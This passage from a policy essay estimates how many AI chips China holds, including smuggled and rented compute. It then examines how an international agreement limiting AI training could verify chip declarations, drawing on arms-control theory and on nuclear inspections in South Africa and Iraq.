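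The total could already be out of date because it leaves out orders for Nvidia's H200, which counts as one H100e. Roughly 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong in November, more than all the legal foreign purchases ChinaTalk counted.

Nick Corvino's demand estimate, in a companion article also called *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, starts with the work that Chinese AI systems do. He estimates that answering users' requests, ranking videos, analysing surveillance footage and similar tasks would keep 237,000 H100e busy around the clock. He assumes that chips assigned to this work are busy 55 per cent of the time, so it needs about 431,000. Adding 128,000 for training gives roughly 558,000. Finally, he assumes that only 20 per cent of all the chips China has bought are in use at any moment:

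558,000 ÷ 0.20 ≈ 2.8 million H100e

The estimate depends most on the final assumption, the 20 per cent utilisation rate. A rate of 10 per cent would give 5.6 million chips, and 30 per cent would give 1.9 million. The calculation also seems to count some idle chips twice. The 558,000 already includes chips waiting for requests and training chips unused between runs, but ChinaTalk defines the 20 per cent as the share of the whole fleet doing anything at a given moment. If so, only working chips should be divided by 0.20. Corvino's yearly training total of 298 million chip-hours averages 34,000 chips in use. Adding the other 237,000 gives 271,000, and dividing that by 0.20 gives only about 1.4 million.

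Corvino's training figure also depends on what Chinese companies disclose. He took the 2.788 million GPU hours that DeepSeek reported for V3 and multiplied them by 1.5, because he believes Chinese developers have strong reasons to understate their computing power.

### How independent the estimates are

CNAS, Epoch AI and ChinaTalk have each estimated chip smuggling, but they share much of their evidence. Epoch used CNAS's figures for the number of dealers and their sales. ChinaTalk took CNAS's total for 2024 and added its own for 2025, using a similar model. It counted CNAS's 140,000 chips as 140,000 H100 equivalents (H100e), although CNAS had assumed that about a third were A100s, which are less powerful. Epoch's comparison puts the CNAS figure for 2024 at about 103,000 H100e. If CNAS's guess about dealers was too high, all three estimates probably are too.

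The estimates also depend on the same few cases. The publication of the Supermicro indictment raised ChinaTalk's median estimate of smuggling in 2025 by 30 per cent, from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e, although no more chips had entered China. Epoch's estimate for the same year is higher, at 480,000 H100e, mainly because Epoch assumes that more of the smuggled chips were Blackwells.

The two ChinaTalk totals have more independent inputs, and according to ChinaTalk, the results were compared only after both were finished. But the demand estimate could reasonably be as low as 1.9 million or as high as 5.6 million, a range that would agree with almost any supply estimate, so the close match at 2.8 million adds little confidence.

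An official Chinese figure provides a better check on the number of chips inside the country. A reader commenting on the ChinaTalk article pointed to a speech on the website of China's National Data Administration, which gave national AI computing capacity as 1,590 exaflop/s at the end of 2025. If that figure is for 16-bit arithmetic, in which an H100 performs about 989 trillion operations per second, it equals about 1.6 million H100s. This is close to ChinaTalk's estimate of 1.8 million, which excludes rented chips, but the speech may have used a different precision, and the government might not count smuggled chips.

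### Customs records

Trade data can test the smuggling estimates more independently because they don't come from journalists or prosecutors. A September 2026 comparison, summarised in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch considers the $3.2 billion gap consistent with smuggling.

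Misdeclared exports from Malaysia could produce such a gap. In October 2026 Malaysian customs officers found 30 AI servers in an airport free-trade zone that the shipper had declared as electronic components, according to The Straits Times' *AI chips worth $15.5 million seized at Malaysia airport, customs authority says*. Officials did not name the destination. If servers like these reached China, they would be missing from Malaysia's recorded server exports, but the importer could declare them correctly in China because US export controls do not bind Chinese customs.

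Part of the gap may have innocent causes. Import values usually include freight and insurance, but these would not make them six times as high as export values. Goods that pass through a free-trade zone may never appear in Malaysia's export figures. World Trade Atlas' *AI compute supply chain* explains that customs codes are too broad to separate AI chips from ordinary processors and PCs, so some of the missing servers may contain no AI chips. If the whole gap consisted of servers with the same mix of chips as in the Supermicro case, it would be about 180,000 H100e. Analysts can't add this figure to the other estimates, because the Supermicro or Megaspeed allegations may cover some of the same servers.

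Import growth alone is even harder to interpret. *Massive 366 percent chip shipment surge to Malaysia* (Tom's Hardware) reports that Taiwan's computer exports to Malaysia rose from $402 million in March 2024 to $1.87 billion in March 2025. Smuggling could explain part of the increase, but so could the many data centres under construction in Malaysia, some of which serve Chinese customers legally.

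Researchers who count only documented shipments find very little smuggling. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit trade, identified 50 diverted shipments to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025, worth a total of $13.4 million. It also found 56 restricted Nvidia chips in six months of purchases by Chinese universities and research institutions. It says these figures almost certainly understate the trade. The $13.4 million is less than half a per cent of the Malaysian customs gap, which suggests either that shipping documents miss nearly all smuggling or that much of the gap has another cause.

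In October 2026 Epoch AI launched an explorer that uses customs and production data to estimate where AI chips have gone, and it updated the database on 12 November. Epoch estimates that 72 per cent of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including chips that China makes itself. ChinaTalk's estimate for chips inside China, 1.8 million H100e, is 9 per cent of the world total it uses. The two shares are close, but the estimates are not independent, because ChinaTalk took many of its sales figures from Epoch.

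### Chinese systems in lists of AI clusters

A national total doesn't show where the chips are. Researchers also compile lists of individual AI clusters, but these cover China poorly. Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026), using Epoch's cluster data, warn that the Chinese figures include only verified systems and are a lower bound. They left China out of their chart of planned clusters because they had too little information. Comparing known American and Chinese clusters would therefore overstate the American lead by an unknown amount.

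Outsiders can sometimes estimate the size of a single large site. In November 2026 Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, had 7 per cent of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre. Smuggled chips may be much harder to locate, because dealers often sell them by the dozen or the hundred and buyers may spread them among many ordinary data centres.

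Epoch AI says its chip ownership data do not track who uses the chips. If ByteDance rents chips from an American company in Malaysia, Epoch AI counts them as American, while ChinaTalk includes them in its estimate of China's supply.

### How much of the uncertainty comes from sanctions

The widths of ChinaTalk's four ranges give a rough breakdown of the uncertainty by cause. Smuggled chips account for 38 per cent of the combined width, rented compute for 39 per cent, Chinese designs for 18 per cent and legal imports for 6 per cent.

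The uncertainty about smuggled chips comes from export controls. Without them, Chinese companies would have bought the chips openly, and analysts could have estimated the number from Nvidia's accounts.

Sanctions explain much of the demand for rented compute but only part of the secrecy around it. Chinese companies rent abroad largely because they can't buy the best chips at home, and some take steps to avoid attention. In a Malaysian case Tom's Hardware described, the data centre asked its Chinese client to register a local company to avoid scrutiny. But US cloud companies also keep their customer lists private for commercial reasons, and until November 2026 no US rule made them report how much they rented to Chinese customers. Zakaria asked the four largest what share of their computing power served companies headquartered in China, and none would tell him. In January 2024 the Biden administration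 proposed requiring cloud companies to identify their foreign customers, but according to ChinaTalk the rule had not taken effect when its article appeared.

The uncertainty about Chinese-designed chips is mostly technical. ChinaTalk attributes it mainly to doubts about how to convert Huawei's chips into H100 equivalents (H100e), and less to doubts about how many chips each company has shipped. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* adds that Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as China's main source of AI compute by rated performance, which may not reflect how well the chips work in practice. Sanctions add to the uncertainty by giving chipmakers reasons to hide their production, but even a full production count would not settle how to convert the chips into H100e.

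Export controls have made legal imports easier to count. Nvidia sold the A100 worldwide, so analysts have to guess how many went to China. Sales of the A800, H800 and H20, which Nvidia made for China to comply with the controls, are a much better guide to China's purchases.

On this rough division, sanctions cause at least 38 per cent of the uncertainty about China's total, and up to 77 per cent if they also cause all the secrecy around rented compute. The true share is probably nearer the lower figure, because a US requirement to report foreign customers would reveal much of the rented compute even if the chip controls remained. Ending the controls would remove the need for smuggling and make the national total easier to estimate, but sellers' accounts would still not show which buildings held the chips.

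## What an agreement on AI compute needs to know about existing chips

An estimate of China's AI compute can be wrong by a factor of two and still help officials judge whether export controls work. An agreement to limit AI compute would need more detailed information, because each government would want a list of the other's sites, a count of the chips at each one, and evidence that both are accurate.

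### Declared chips and hidden clusters

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide verification into two tasks. Inspectors have to check that a party uses its declared chips as it says, and they have to check that it has left nothing large out of its declaration. By "large" they mean thousands of high-end AI chips working for several months. Each task splits into two questions:

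| Task | Question | Example of a violation | Possible evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declared uses | Did the work happen as described? | Reporting a training run as a weather simulation | Repeating random parts of the work on trusted chips |
| Declared uses | Does the work obey the rules? | Openly deploying a model that lacks a required approval | Tests of the model |
| Undeclared uses | Do known data centres do any unreported work? | Adding a secret training run to the declared work | Power meters and records of network traffic |
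| Undeclared uses | Are there any hidden clusters? | Running smuggled chips in an unmarked building | Tracking of chips from the factory, whistleblowers, intelligence |

A government that wanted to cheat would choose the violation inspectors were least likely to catch. If inspectors had a 90 per cent chance of detecting a forbidden training run in a declared data centre but only a 20 per cent chance of finding a hidden cluster, the government would hide a cluster. The system would then be about 20 per cent effective, and better monitoring of declared sites would not raise that figure.

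Inspectors can check how declared chips were used by adding up chip-hours, but they can't do this for a cluster they don't know about. A site with 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If the declared work accounts for only 4.4 million and power meters show that the chips were busy throughout, about 2.8 million chip-hours are unaccounted for, about as many as DeepSeek reported using to train V3.

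To rule out hidden clusters, Baker and colleagues suggest tracking random samples of chips from manufacture to destruction. They concede that chips already in use would be "a challenge", though inspectors might be able to retroactively verify who owns many of them and where they are. They expect inspections of suspicious buildings to miss well-hidden sites and training runs split among many small clusters. They have more confidence in informants, because large projects involve many people who could report them. OpenAI credited 287 of its own people with contributing to GPT-4. But a warehouse of idle smuggled chips needs far fewer staff than a training run, so it has fewer potential informants.

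### Locating chips once and then watching them

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) proposes locating each chip once and monitoring it from then on. In the simplest version, governments report which data centres hold AI chips, inspectors visit and check a random sample, and a registry records who owns each chip and where it is. Security cameras show whether anyone moves the chips between visits. Governments could do this with existing technology if they were willing to admit the inspectors.

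A more advanced version would have each chip prove its location by answering signals from servers at known places. The delay before each answer limits how far away the chip can be. Scher and Thiergart expect this to take at least two years to develop. A state with physical access to a chip might extract the secret key that identifies it and let another device answer in its place.

New chips are easier to track than older ones because the most advanced come from fewer than 20 factories. Millions of older chips are already in use, and Scher and Thiergart know of no central record of where they are. They would still rather trace chips than search for secret data centres, because few of the world's tens of thousands of data centres hold AI chips, and several smaller sites may be able to train one model together. Their method also depends on preventing smuggling, since a chip that leaves the recorded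 supply chain before the first count may never enter the registry.

### A 120-day inventory

Scher later co-wrote a complete draft agreement, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would ban AI training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations and require approval for runs above 10²². DeepSeek's V4-Pro took about 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations to train, almost ten times the proposed limit. The drafters work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US non-profit that wants governments to halt the development of AI much smarter than humans. They accept that neither the US nor the Chinese government is ready to sign such an agreement.

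Under the draft agreement, each party would have 120 days to find every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents on its territory, list it in a register and bring it into a declared facility. Large data centres could stay where they are, while owners of small clusters might have to move their chips and use them remotely. The register would give the location, type and number of the chips, how they are connected, and their serial numbers where available. Parties would update it every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. A broken chip would count as working until inspectors had certified its destruction.

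The limit of 16 H100e follows from the limits on training. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s running at half their peak 8-bit speed would take 7.3 days to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴. Two ordinary servers with eight H100s each would be exempt, but adding a third in the same building would bring all three under the agreement. One server with eight B200s, the kind of chip in the largest alleged smuggling cases, comes to about 20 H100e and would have to be declared.

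The draft also limits memory to 1,280 gigabytes, which partly corrects for the H100e's undercounting of chips built to run models for users. Fourteen H20s, with 96 gigabytes each, would exceed that limit even though their combined arithmetic speed is about that of two H100s.

An undeclared stock of chips is harder to find if its owners divide it among many small sites. The table shows which sites Scher and colleagues assess that governments could find, and how many sites it would take to hold 660,000 H100e, the median estimate of what smugglers had brought into China by the end of 2025.

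| Size of each site (H100e) | Sites needed for 660,000 H100e | Chance of finding each site |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 7 | Easy to find |
| 10,000 | 66 | Probably fairly easy |
| 1,000 | 660 | Unclear |
| 100 | 6,600 | Possibly quite difficult |
| 16 | 41,250 | Exempt, if the owner doesn't link or rotate them to evade the rules |

Scher and Thiergart were less optimistic in 2024, suggesting that searching for data centres might work for sites with more than 50,000 chips. Either way, a government could hide a large stock only by scattering it, which would make the chips less useful for training a large model. But Scher and Thiergart warn that groups of perhaps 5,000 chips could still train a model jointly. The whole stock would fit in 132 sites of that size.

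### What a declaration without smuggled chips would miss

Suppose that China declared all the chips it had made or bought lawfully, about 1.2 million H100e at the end of 2025, and left out the smuggled ones. The figure of 1.2 million is roughly what Epoch AI's estimates imply. The omitted share of the true total would be

smuggled chips ÷ (declared chips + smuggled chips).

Using Epoch's median, this is 660,000 ÷ 1,860,000, or about 35 per cent. The table also gives the result for the ends of Epoch's 90 per cent range and for ChinaTalk's median estimates, which put more chips in the lawful and domestic categories and fewer in the smuggled one.

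| Estimate of smuggling | Declared (H100e) | Omitted (H100e) | Omitted share | Equivalent clusters of 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch, low | 1,200,000 | 290,000 | 19% | 3 |
| Epoch, median | 1,200,000 | 660,000 | 35% | 7 |
| Epoch, high | 1,200,000 | 1,600,000 | 57% | 16 |
| ChinaTalk, median | 1,364,000 | 452,000 | 25% | 5 |

Even one of these clusters would matter under the draft agreement, because 100,000 H100e would reach the 10²⁴ limit in just under three hours, on the assumptions that Scher and colleagues use for 16 chips. No existing evidence suggests that anyone has gathered smuggled chips into clusters of that size, but a negotiator couldn't rule out either three hidden clusters or sixteen.

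China would face a similar problem with the American declaration. If the world has about 20 million H100e, 72 per cent of them in the United States, a US declaration that left out 5 per cent would omit about 720,000 H100e, more than the median estimate of all smuggled chips in China. Scher and colleagues expect each government to assume that the other is hiding chips. They argue that the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total, so a small percentage of the American stock would deserve as much attention as a large percentage of China's.

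US chip owners have different reasons for secrecy than Chinese owners do. They may want to protect trade secrets or military work, but they have no illegal imports to hide from their own government. Congress could require them to report their chips, and the government could compare the reports with sales records. That check would not work for chips that reached China through front companies.

### Why a government might leave chips out

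An honest Chinese declaration of AI chips would give US prosecutors evidence for criminal cases. In the Supermicro case, prosecutors have specified only some of the servers they say reached China. A register with serial numbers could show how many arrived and who has them now. Investigators could then use the manufacturer's sales records to trace other servers back to their first buyers. The Chinese owner's suppliers abroad could go to prison, and the US could add the owner to its Entity List.

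Exposing its smugglers would be risky for China because the agreement might fail. If the United States withdrew after a year, China would have given up its smuggling routes and would still face the export controls. If the agreement worked, China would lose little, because inspectors would be tracking all new chips and the routes would be closed anyway.

Declaring domestic chips carries a similar risk, because a count of Huawei's Ascends could expose the dies Huawei obtained from TSMC and the scale of SMIC's production. So China might not willingly declare even the 1.2 million H100e in the example.

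Baker and colleagues consider it less sensitive for countries to declare who owns chips than how the owners use them, because a list of data centres doesn't contain the models and algorithms that a competitor would want to steal. They acknowledge that an enemy could use such a list to choose military targets, but note that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were. That comparison is reasonable for two countries that built their own weapons, but less reassuring for a country that depends on its rival's suppliers, because the rival could use a list of its hardware to decide which supplies to cut off.

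If China declared only some of its smuggled chips, the United States could not tell how many were missing. Suppose instead that China declared them all, and the true number was 300,000 H100e, near the bottom of Epoch's range. US officials who believed the median estimate would conclude that China was hiding another 360,000. China would have exposed its suppliers and still looked dishonest, so uncertainty about smuggling also gives it less reason to be honest.

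The problem would continue after the agreement took effect. If inspectors found 5,000 undeclared H100s two years later, China might have hidden them at the start to protect a supplier and never used them for forbidden work, or it might have acquired them since for a secret training project. The date of manufacture would show which only for chips made after tracking began. An older chip could have been in the country all along or come from another country's undeclared stock.

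Under the draft agreement, the omission would be a violation in either case, but the two cases would call for very different responses. For ambiguous findings, Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors first ask for an explanation, then move to focused investigations, temporary shutdowns or partial penalties if necessary. A government with an innocent explanation might still hesitate to give it, because it would have to admit that its first declaration was false. That admission would look worse the longer the government waited to correct the declaration.

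### When inspection reveals too much

Political scientists have studied this problem in other kinds of arms control. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that fear of cheating alone can't explain the shortage of agreements, because a state could prove its compliance by letting inspectors look everywhere. States refuse because inspectors would also learn things a rival could exploit. A workable agreement has to reveal enough to show that a state is complying without giving its rival a useful advantage.

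In their model one state might arm in secret and another monitors it. If the small discount for delay is left out, the first state complies when

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λ × G − k

Here λ is the chance that a secret attempt to arm succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that monitoring detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded. S is the value the agreement creates by avoiding an arms race, and also the most the other state can offer as a reward for complying. G is what the cheat gains from success, compared with being caught and punished, and k is what the cheat gives up by trying. The left side is the expected loss from cheating, and the right side the expected gain.

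With invented values of S = 10, G = 30, k = 1 and λ = 0.2, the condition becomes 2 + 8τ ≥ 5, so monitoring must detect at least 37.5 per cent of attempts. If the state begins with a hidden stock of chips, a secret project could succeed sooner. Raising λ to 0.3 to reflect this changes the condition to 3 + 7τ ≥ 8, so monitoring must detect at least 71 per cent of attempts.

The need for security sets an upper limit on τ. Suppose inspections that detect more than half of all attempts would also reveal enough for the monitoring state to prefer breaking the agreement. A deal is then possible in the first case, with τ between 37.5 and 50 per cent, but impossible in the second. Inspectors demand more access when chips are hidden, and granting it is more dangerous because of the sanctions that led owners to hide them.

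In Coe and Vaynman's model, the monitoring state can respond to suspected arming with an invasion, a military build-up or sanctions meant to weaken the other side's forces, all of which are costly ways to preserve its power. However, they assume that monitoring sometimes misses cheating but never raises a false alarm. An undeclared stock of chips left over from before the agreement could look like new cheating, so inspectors of AI chips would probably have a harder job than those in the model.

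Coe and Vaynman expect inspections to be more intrusive when the restricted goods are small, easy to spread among many sites and similar to civilian goods, and more threatening when the sites hold other secrets or the state is generally closed. A cloud company's data centre contains commercial secrets, but a supercomputer at the National University of Defense Technology may also hold military ones, which could make inspecting it more threatening. China is more closed than the United States, so the same inspection would probably reveal more there that outsiders didn't already know.

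"Why Arms Control Is So Rare" tests its argument on the dispute over Iraq's weapons after the Gulf War, the years between the world wars and the Cold War. In the interwar period, Britain resisted inspections because it feared they would expose its military weaknesses, while France insisted on them because it distrusted Germany. The most successful agreements limited large warships, which each navy could count through espionage. Satellites and spies could similarly check a limit on data centres with 100,000 chips without a full register, but they couldn't do the same for thousands of small clusters.

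The problem may be less severe for AI chips. US intelligence agencies may already know about many of the smuggled ones, and a declaration can help sanctions only to the extent that it tells officials something new. The two states' incentives, which are fixed in the example, could also change. In a later book, Vaynman argues that political uncertainty, such as a change of leader, can make arms control possible, and that states that expect deception sometimes take a calculated risk on an agreement with intensive verification. A government alarmed by a serious AI accident might likewise accept exposure that it would refuse today.

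### Whether controls leave fewer places to inspect

Export controls also make verification easier in one respect. Scher and Thiergart argue that controls can concentrate advanced chips in fewer countries, so an agreement needs the cooperation of fewer governments. Baker and colleagues suggest using export controls to keep AI hardware in states that cooperate. Epoch estimates that the United States and China together have about 82 per cent of the AI compute sold since 2022, so an agreement between the two would cover most of it.

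This benefit comes mainly from controls on countries other than China. China would have to join any serious agreement regardless, so controls on China don't reduce the number of governments that must negotiate. They may even increase it. Chinese companies rent the equivalent of an estimated one million H100s abroad, partly because they can't buy the best chips at home, and an agreement would need Malaysia's help to inspect the chips there. The US rule of November 2026 counteracts this by curbing such rentals.

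Controls may also have reduced the number of chips in China, which matters more than the share that is hidden. If China had been free to buy chips and now had 5 million H100e, it would need to hide only 13 per cent of them to match the 660,000 in the example above. A country that bought its chips openly would have less reason to hide any, but a government planning to break an agreement would have more chips to do it with. It is therefore unclear whether the undeclared stock would have been smaller without controls.

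Export controls have a mixed effect on tracking new chips too. Restrictions on chipmaking equipment help keep the most advanced production in a small number of factories, where inspectors could record each chip as it is made. But restrictions on chips have encouraged China to expand its own production, and its manufacturers have reasons to conceal how much they make. Scher and Thiergart note that tracking the supply chain would become less effective if alternative ways of making chips became practical.

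Export controls might make an international agreement unnecessary for a while. If the United States kept a large lead and protected its models from theft, it could regulate the most advanced AI through domestic law. Evidence that Chinese developers have used smuggled or rented Blackwell chips suggests that export controls alone don't provide such a lead.

### How quickly a hidden stock loses importance

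Negotiators might reasonably decide to ignore old chips if new ones will soon outnumber them. Epoch estimates in *AI chips* that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If that continues and few chips go out of use, total compute will eventually grow at about the same rate. At that rate, a hidden stock that makes up 3 per cent of the world total today would make up 3 ÷ 2.5², or about 0.5 per cent, in two years.

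Old chips may become outdated even faster for running AI agents, which carry out long tasks on a user's behalf. Epoch AI found that the world's capacity for this work grew 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold for 8-bit compute, because newer hardware has better memory and faster connections between chips. At that rate, a stock with 3 per cent of the world's capacity for running agents would, with no new chips, have about 0.14 per cent after two years.

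This argument is good if the main fear is that a rival will use hidden chips to overtake everyone else. It is weaker if the fear is that someone will train a model with a particular dangerous ability, because the compute needed for a given ability is also falling. Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a fixed stock of chips could do nine times as much after two years.

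China's total is also growing more slowly than the world's. Official figures put its AI computing capacity at 1,590 exaflop/s at the end of 2025 and 2,592 exaflop/s in a report published in November 2026. That is growth of roughly 1.7-fold a year if the two agencies behind the figures count in the same way, which is uncertain. The table applies the three rates to a hidden stock of 660,000 H100e that neither grows nor wears out.

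| Years after the first count | Share of world compute | Share of China's compute | Compute needed at the start for the same result (H100e) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0% | 35% | 660,000 |
| 1 | 1.2% | 21% | 2.0 million |
| 2 | 0.5% | 12% | 5.9 million |
| 3 | 0.2% | 7% | 17.8 million |

After two years, the omitted chips would be a negligible share of the world total but still about an eighth of China's. The last column is the most worrying but also the least certain, because it assumes that algorithms keep improving at the past rate. The draft agreement would restrict AI research partly to prevent that. If the restrictions worked, the hidden chips would gain much less from better algorithms.

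A strict limit on training would weaken the argument from ageing in another way. The calculation compares hidden chips with all the other chips in the world, but under the draft agreement nobody could lawfully use those for a large training run. A government with 100,000 undeclared H100e could then train a larger model than any lawful developer, even if its chips were several years old and a tiny share of the world's total. Under a looser agreement that only required developers to test their largest models, lawful developers would keep training larger models, and old chips would matter less.

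Negotiators could wait for old hidden chips to become unimportant only if new ones also stopped arriving. Epoch's median estimate is that about 480,000 of the 660,000 smuggled H100e entered China in 2025, which leaves roughly 180,000 for 2024. If those figures are right, smuggling grew about 2.7-fold in a year, slightly faster than worldwide sales. At that rate, hidden chips would not shrink as a share of the world total.

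## Declarations under sanctions: South Africa, Iraq and Iran

No government has yet declared its AI chips under an international agreement, but South Africa, Iraq and Iran all had to account for nuclear programmes while under sanctions. Each made declarations to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. Their cases help to show whether sanctions make governments disclose less, and whether inspectors can rebuild a baseline inventory that was false or has lapsed.

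### South Africa

South Africa secretly built six nuclear devices while under a UN arms embargo and a growing number of trade sanctions against apartheid. In 1985 the IAEA called on its members to halt nuclear cooperation with the country, according to the University of Maryland's digital archive. President F. W. de Klerk ordered engineers to dismantle the devices in February 1990. They melted down the highly enriched uranium, the explosive material in the devices, and the last of it left the weapons programme on 6 September 1991. Ten days later South Africa signed an agreement that opened all its nuclear material to inspection.

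South Africa declared the enriched uranium that October but did not mention the weapons, according to the Belfer Center's *Verifying the Dismantlement of South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program*. Kelley (2023), a US weapons engineer who took part in the IAEA's work in both South Africa and Iraq, points out in *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament* that South Africa had no legal duty to say what the uranium had been for.

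Inspectors learned of South Africa's nuclear weapons programme from the government's own disclosure. The IAEA's *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* (1992) describes a visit to Vastrap, a military range in the Kalahari desert, where the team's hosts said the air force used a large metal building as a store and workshop. The team found no evidence of nuclear testing. Six months after that report, South Africa disclosed that it had dug two shafts at Vastrap for underground nuclear tests, which it never carried out. President de Klerk made the announcement on 24 March 1993, the day after officials finished destroying most of the programme's classified papers.

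Waldo Stumpf, who headed South Africa's Atomic Energy Corporation, said the government had kept quiet about its nuclear weapons program because it feared confrontational inspections like those in Iraq. Fear of sanctions explains the delay less well, because the United States lifted most of its economic sanctions in July 1991 in response to political reforms, without requiring South Africa to disclose the program.

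After the disclosure, inspectors had to work out how much highly enriched uranium South Africa had ever made. An enrichment plant splits natural uranium into a little enriched product and a lot of depleted waste. The U-235 that goes in must equal the U-235 that comes out, apart from small losses, so

product = feed × (feed share − waste share) ÷ (product share − waste share),

where each share is the fraction of the uranium that is U-235. Suppose, using invented quantities, that a plant processed 100,000 kilograms of natural uranium (0.711 per cent U-235) into product at 90 per cent. If the waste contained 0.45 per cent, the plant made about 291 kilograms of product. If it contained 0.40 per cent, the plant made about 347 kilograms. An error of a twentieth of a percentage point in measuring the waste could therefore hide 56 kilograms of product. That much contains about 50 kilograms of U-235,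 twice the amount the IAEA treats as enough for a bomb.

Staff at South Africa's pilot enrichment plant had measured the enriched product well, but they had no formal programme for checking their measurements of the waste, which managers considered nearly worthless. In 1992, inspectors found that the plant's U-235 balance did not add up.

*The Denuclearization of Africa* (IAEA, 1993) reports that the IAEA team greatly reduced the discrepancy by consulting Atomic Energy Corporation officials and re-examining the plant's historical records in detail. As a separate check, the team assessed how much highly enriched uranium the plant could have produced. It examined many thousands of operating records, including those for periods when the plant was shut down, and technical reports on chemical losses specific to the plant's process. It also examined records of electricity consumption since 1980,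 which would have been hard to reconcile with a large amount of unreported enrichment. In September 1993 the IAEA concluded that the plant's possible output was consistent with South Africa's declaration.

This reconstruction depended partly on luck, because the safeguards agreement required South Africa to keep records for only five years, but many went back to the mid-1970s. The weapons programme's managers regarded natural and depleted uranium as ordinary metal and kept no record of what the programme received, so inspectors could not check those amounts in the same way.

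Sanctions limited what South Africa disclosed about its suppliers. In 1992 the Atomic Energy Corporation refused to identify the foreign companies that had sold it uranium outside IAEA safeguards, and it withheld the shipping documents. Before the weapons visits of 1993, South Africa and the IAEA agreed that inspectors would not investigate foreign sources of equipment, materials or expertise. Kelley explains that such an investigation could have led to the prosecution of people and companies still in South Africa for breaking sanctions. He considers the restriction reasonable and says it did not stop the inspectors from resolving the case. They did not need the suppliers' names because the enrichment had taken place in South Africa and the plant's records showed how much it had produced.

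Even with South Africa's cooperation, it took the IAEA until 2010, 19 years after the first declaration, to formally conclude that all of the country's nuclear material was in peaceful use or accounted for.

### Iraq

Iraq had been under a UN trade embargo since it invaded Kuwait in August 1990. After its defeat, the UN Security Council's *Resolution 687 (1991)* required it to declare and give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and its long-range missiles. The ban on buying Iraqi oil would end once the Council agreed that Iraq had done so, which in principle gave Iraq a strong financial reason to be honest.

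Iraq's first nuclear declaration was a few paragraphs long and listed only what the IAEA already knew about. The Federation of American Scientists quotes a later IAEA report that Iraq had removed enrichment equipment from two sites, hidden it, and refused inspectors access to the hiding places. After a confrontation over the equipment, Iraq issued a fuller declaration on 7 July 1991, but still denied the purpose of its main weapons development site. Kelley says Iraqi officials expected inspections to end quickly, after which they could resume the banned programmes. This suggests that Iraq lied mainly to keep its weapons work, and would have had reason to lie even without sanctions.

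In Iraq, inspectors learned more from documents than from declarations. In September 1991 they raided two office buildings and took reports describing the weapons programme. They also collected tens of thousands of pages of telexes, tenders and purchase orders, which they used to trace Iraq's foreign suppliers. Kelley writes that this information was vital to strengthening export controls after the war. A government that relies on smugglers could conclude that letting inspectors see its purchasing records would expose its suppliers and lead to tighter controls.

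Iraq also had reason to doubt that honest declarations would bring sanctions relief. President George H. W. Bush said in May 1991 that he did not want sanctions lifted while Saddam Hussein was in power. In 1997 Madeleine Albright, the US Secretary of State, rejected the argument that sanctions should end if Iraq met its obligations on weapons of mass destruction. The United States could veto any Council decision to lift the embargo, so these statements greatly weakened the promise in Resolution 687.

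Iraq became more open in 1995 for a different reason. Hussein Kamel, Saddam's son-in-law and the military head of the nuclear weapons programme, defected to Jordan. Iraqi officials blamed him for the earlier obstruction and, on 20 August, handed over a large cache of documents, according to the IAEA. By October 1997 the agency had found no significant discrepancies between Iraq's revised declaration and the agency's own picture of the programme. Getting there had taken 573 inspections and 5,057 person-days, by the count of Iraq's National Monitoring Directorate in *Iraq's fullfillment of the obligations under section C of UNSCR 687* (1997).

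Inspectors rebuilt the nuclear baseline, but this wasn't enough to end the sanctions because Resolution 687 covered all the banned weapons. UNSCOM, the UN commission in charge of the non-nuclear ones, still rejected Iraq's account of its biological programme in its October 1997 report (UNSCOM 1997). Iraq had made that account harder to verify in 1991 by secretly destroying weapons and keeping few records. Inspectors had made similar mistakes. Kelley recalls that they destroyed centrifuge parts before anyone had studied them, which also destroyed the evidence of how Iraq's designs had developed.

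The IAEA also warned that any attempt to prove that a whole country contained no easily hidden objects would leave some uncertainty. Opponents of Iraq could exploit that uncertainty with almost any rumour. In 1992 informants claimed that Iraq had buried highly enriched uranium in graveyards. Inspectors thought this technically implausible and did not dig, but critics later cited claims like this, which inspectors had not pursued, as a reason to keep the sanctions.

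The UN and the IAEA withdrew their inspectors in December 1998, just before the United States and Britain bombed Iraq. Iraq then refused to let them return until late 2002, when it told them truthfully that it had no nuclear weapons programme. The IAEA found Iraq's new declaration consistent with the one it had reviewed in 1998. The US government still did not believe Iraq and invaded in March 2003. The Iraq Survey Group, a US intelligence team that searched the country after the invasion, found no nuclear programme.

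Some writers blame Saddam for the disbelief, arguing that he kept his enemies guessing to deter them. Kelley, a former deputy leader of the nuclear inspection team, disputes this because Iraqi officials offered inspectors every assistance in 2002. He was not a neutral observer, but the inspectors' nuclear findings proved correct. Iraq's earlier lies gave people good reason to doubt its later denials, but they don't explain why the US government also discounted the inspectors, who had independent evidence.

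### Iran and continuity of knowledge

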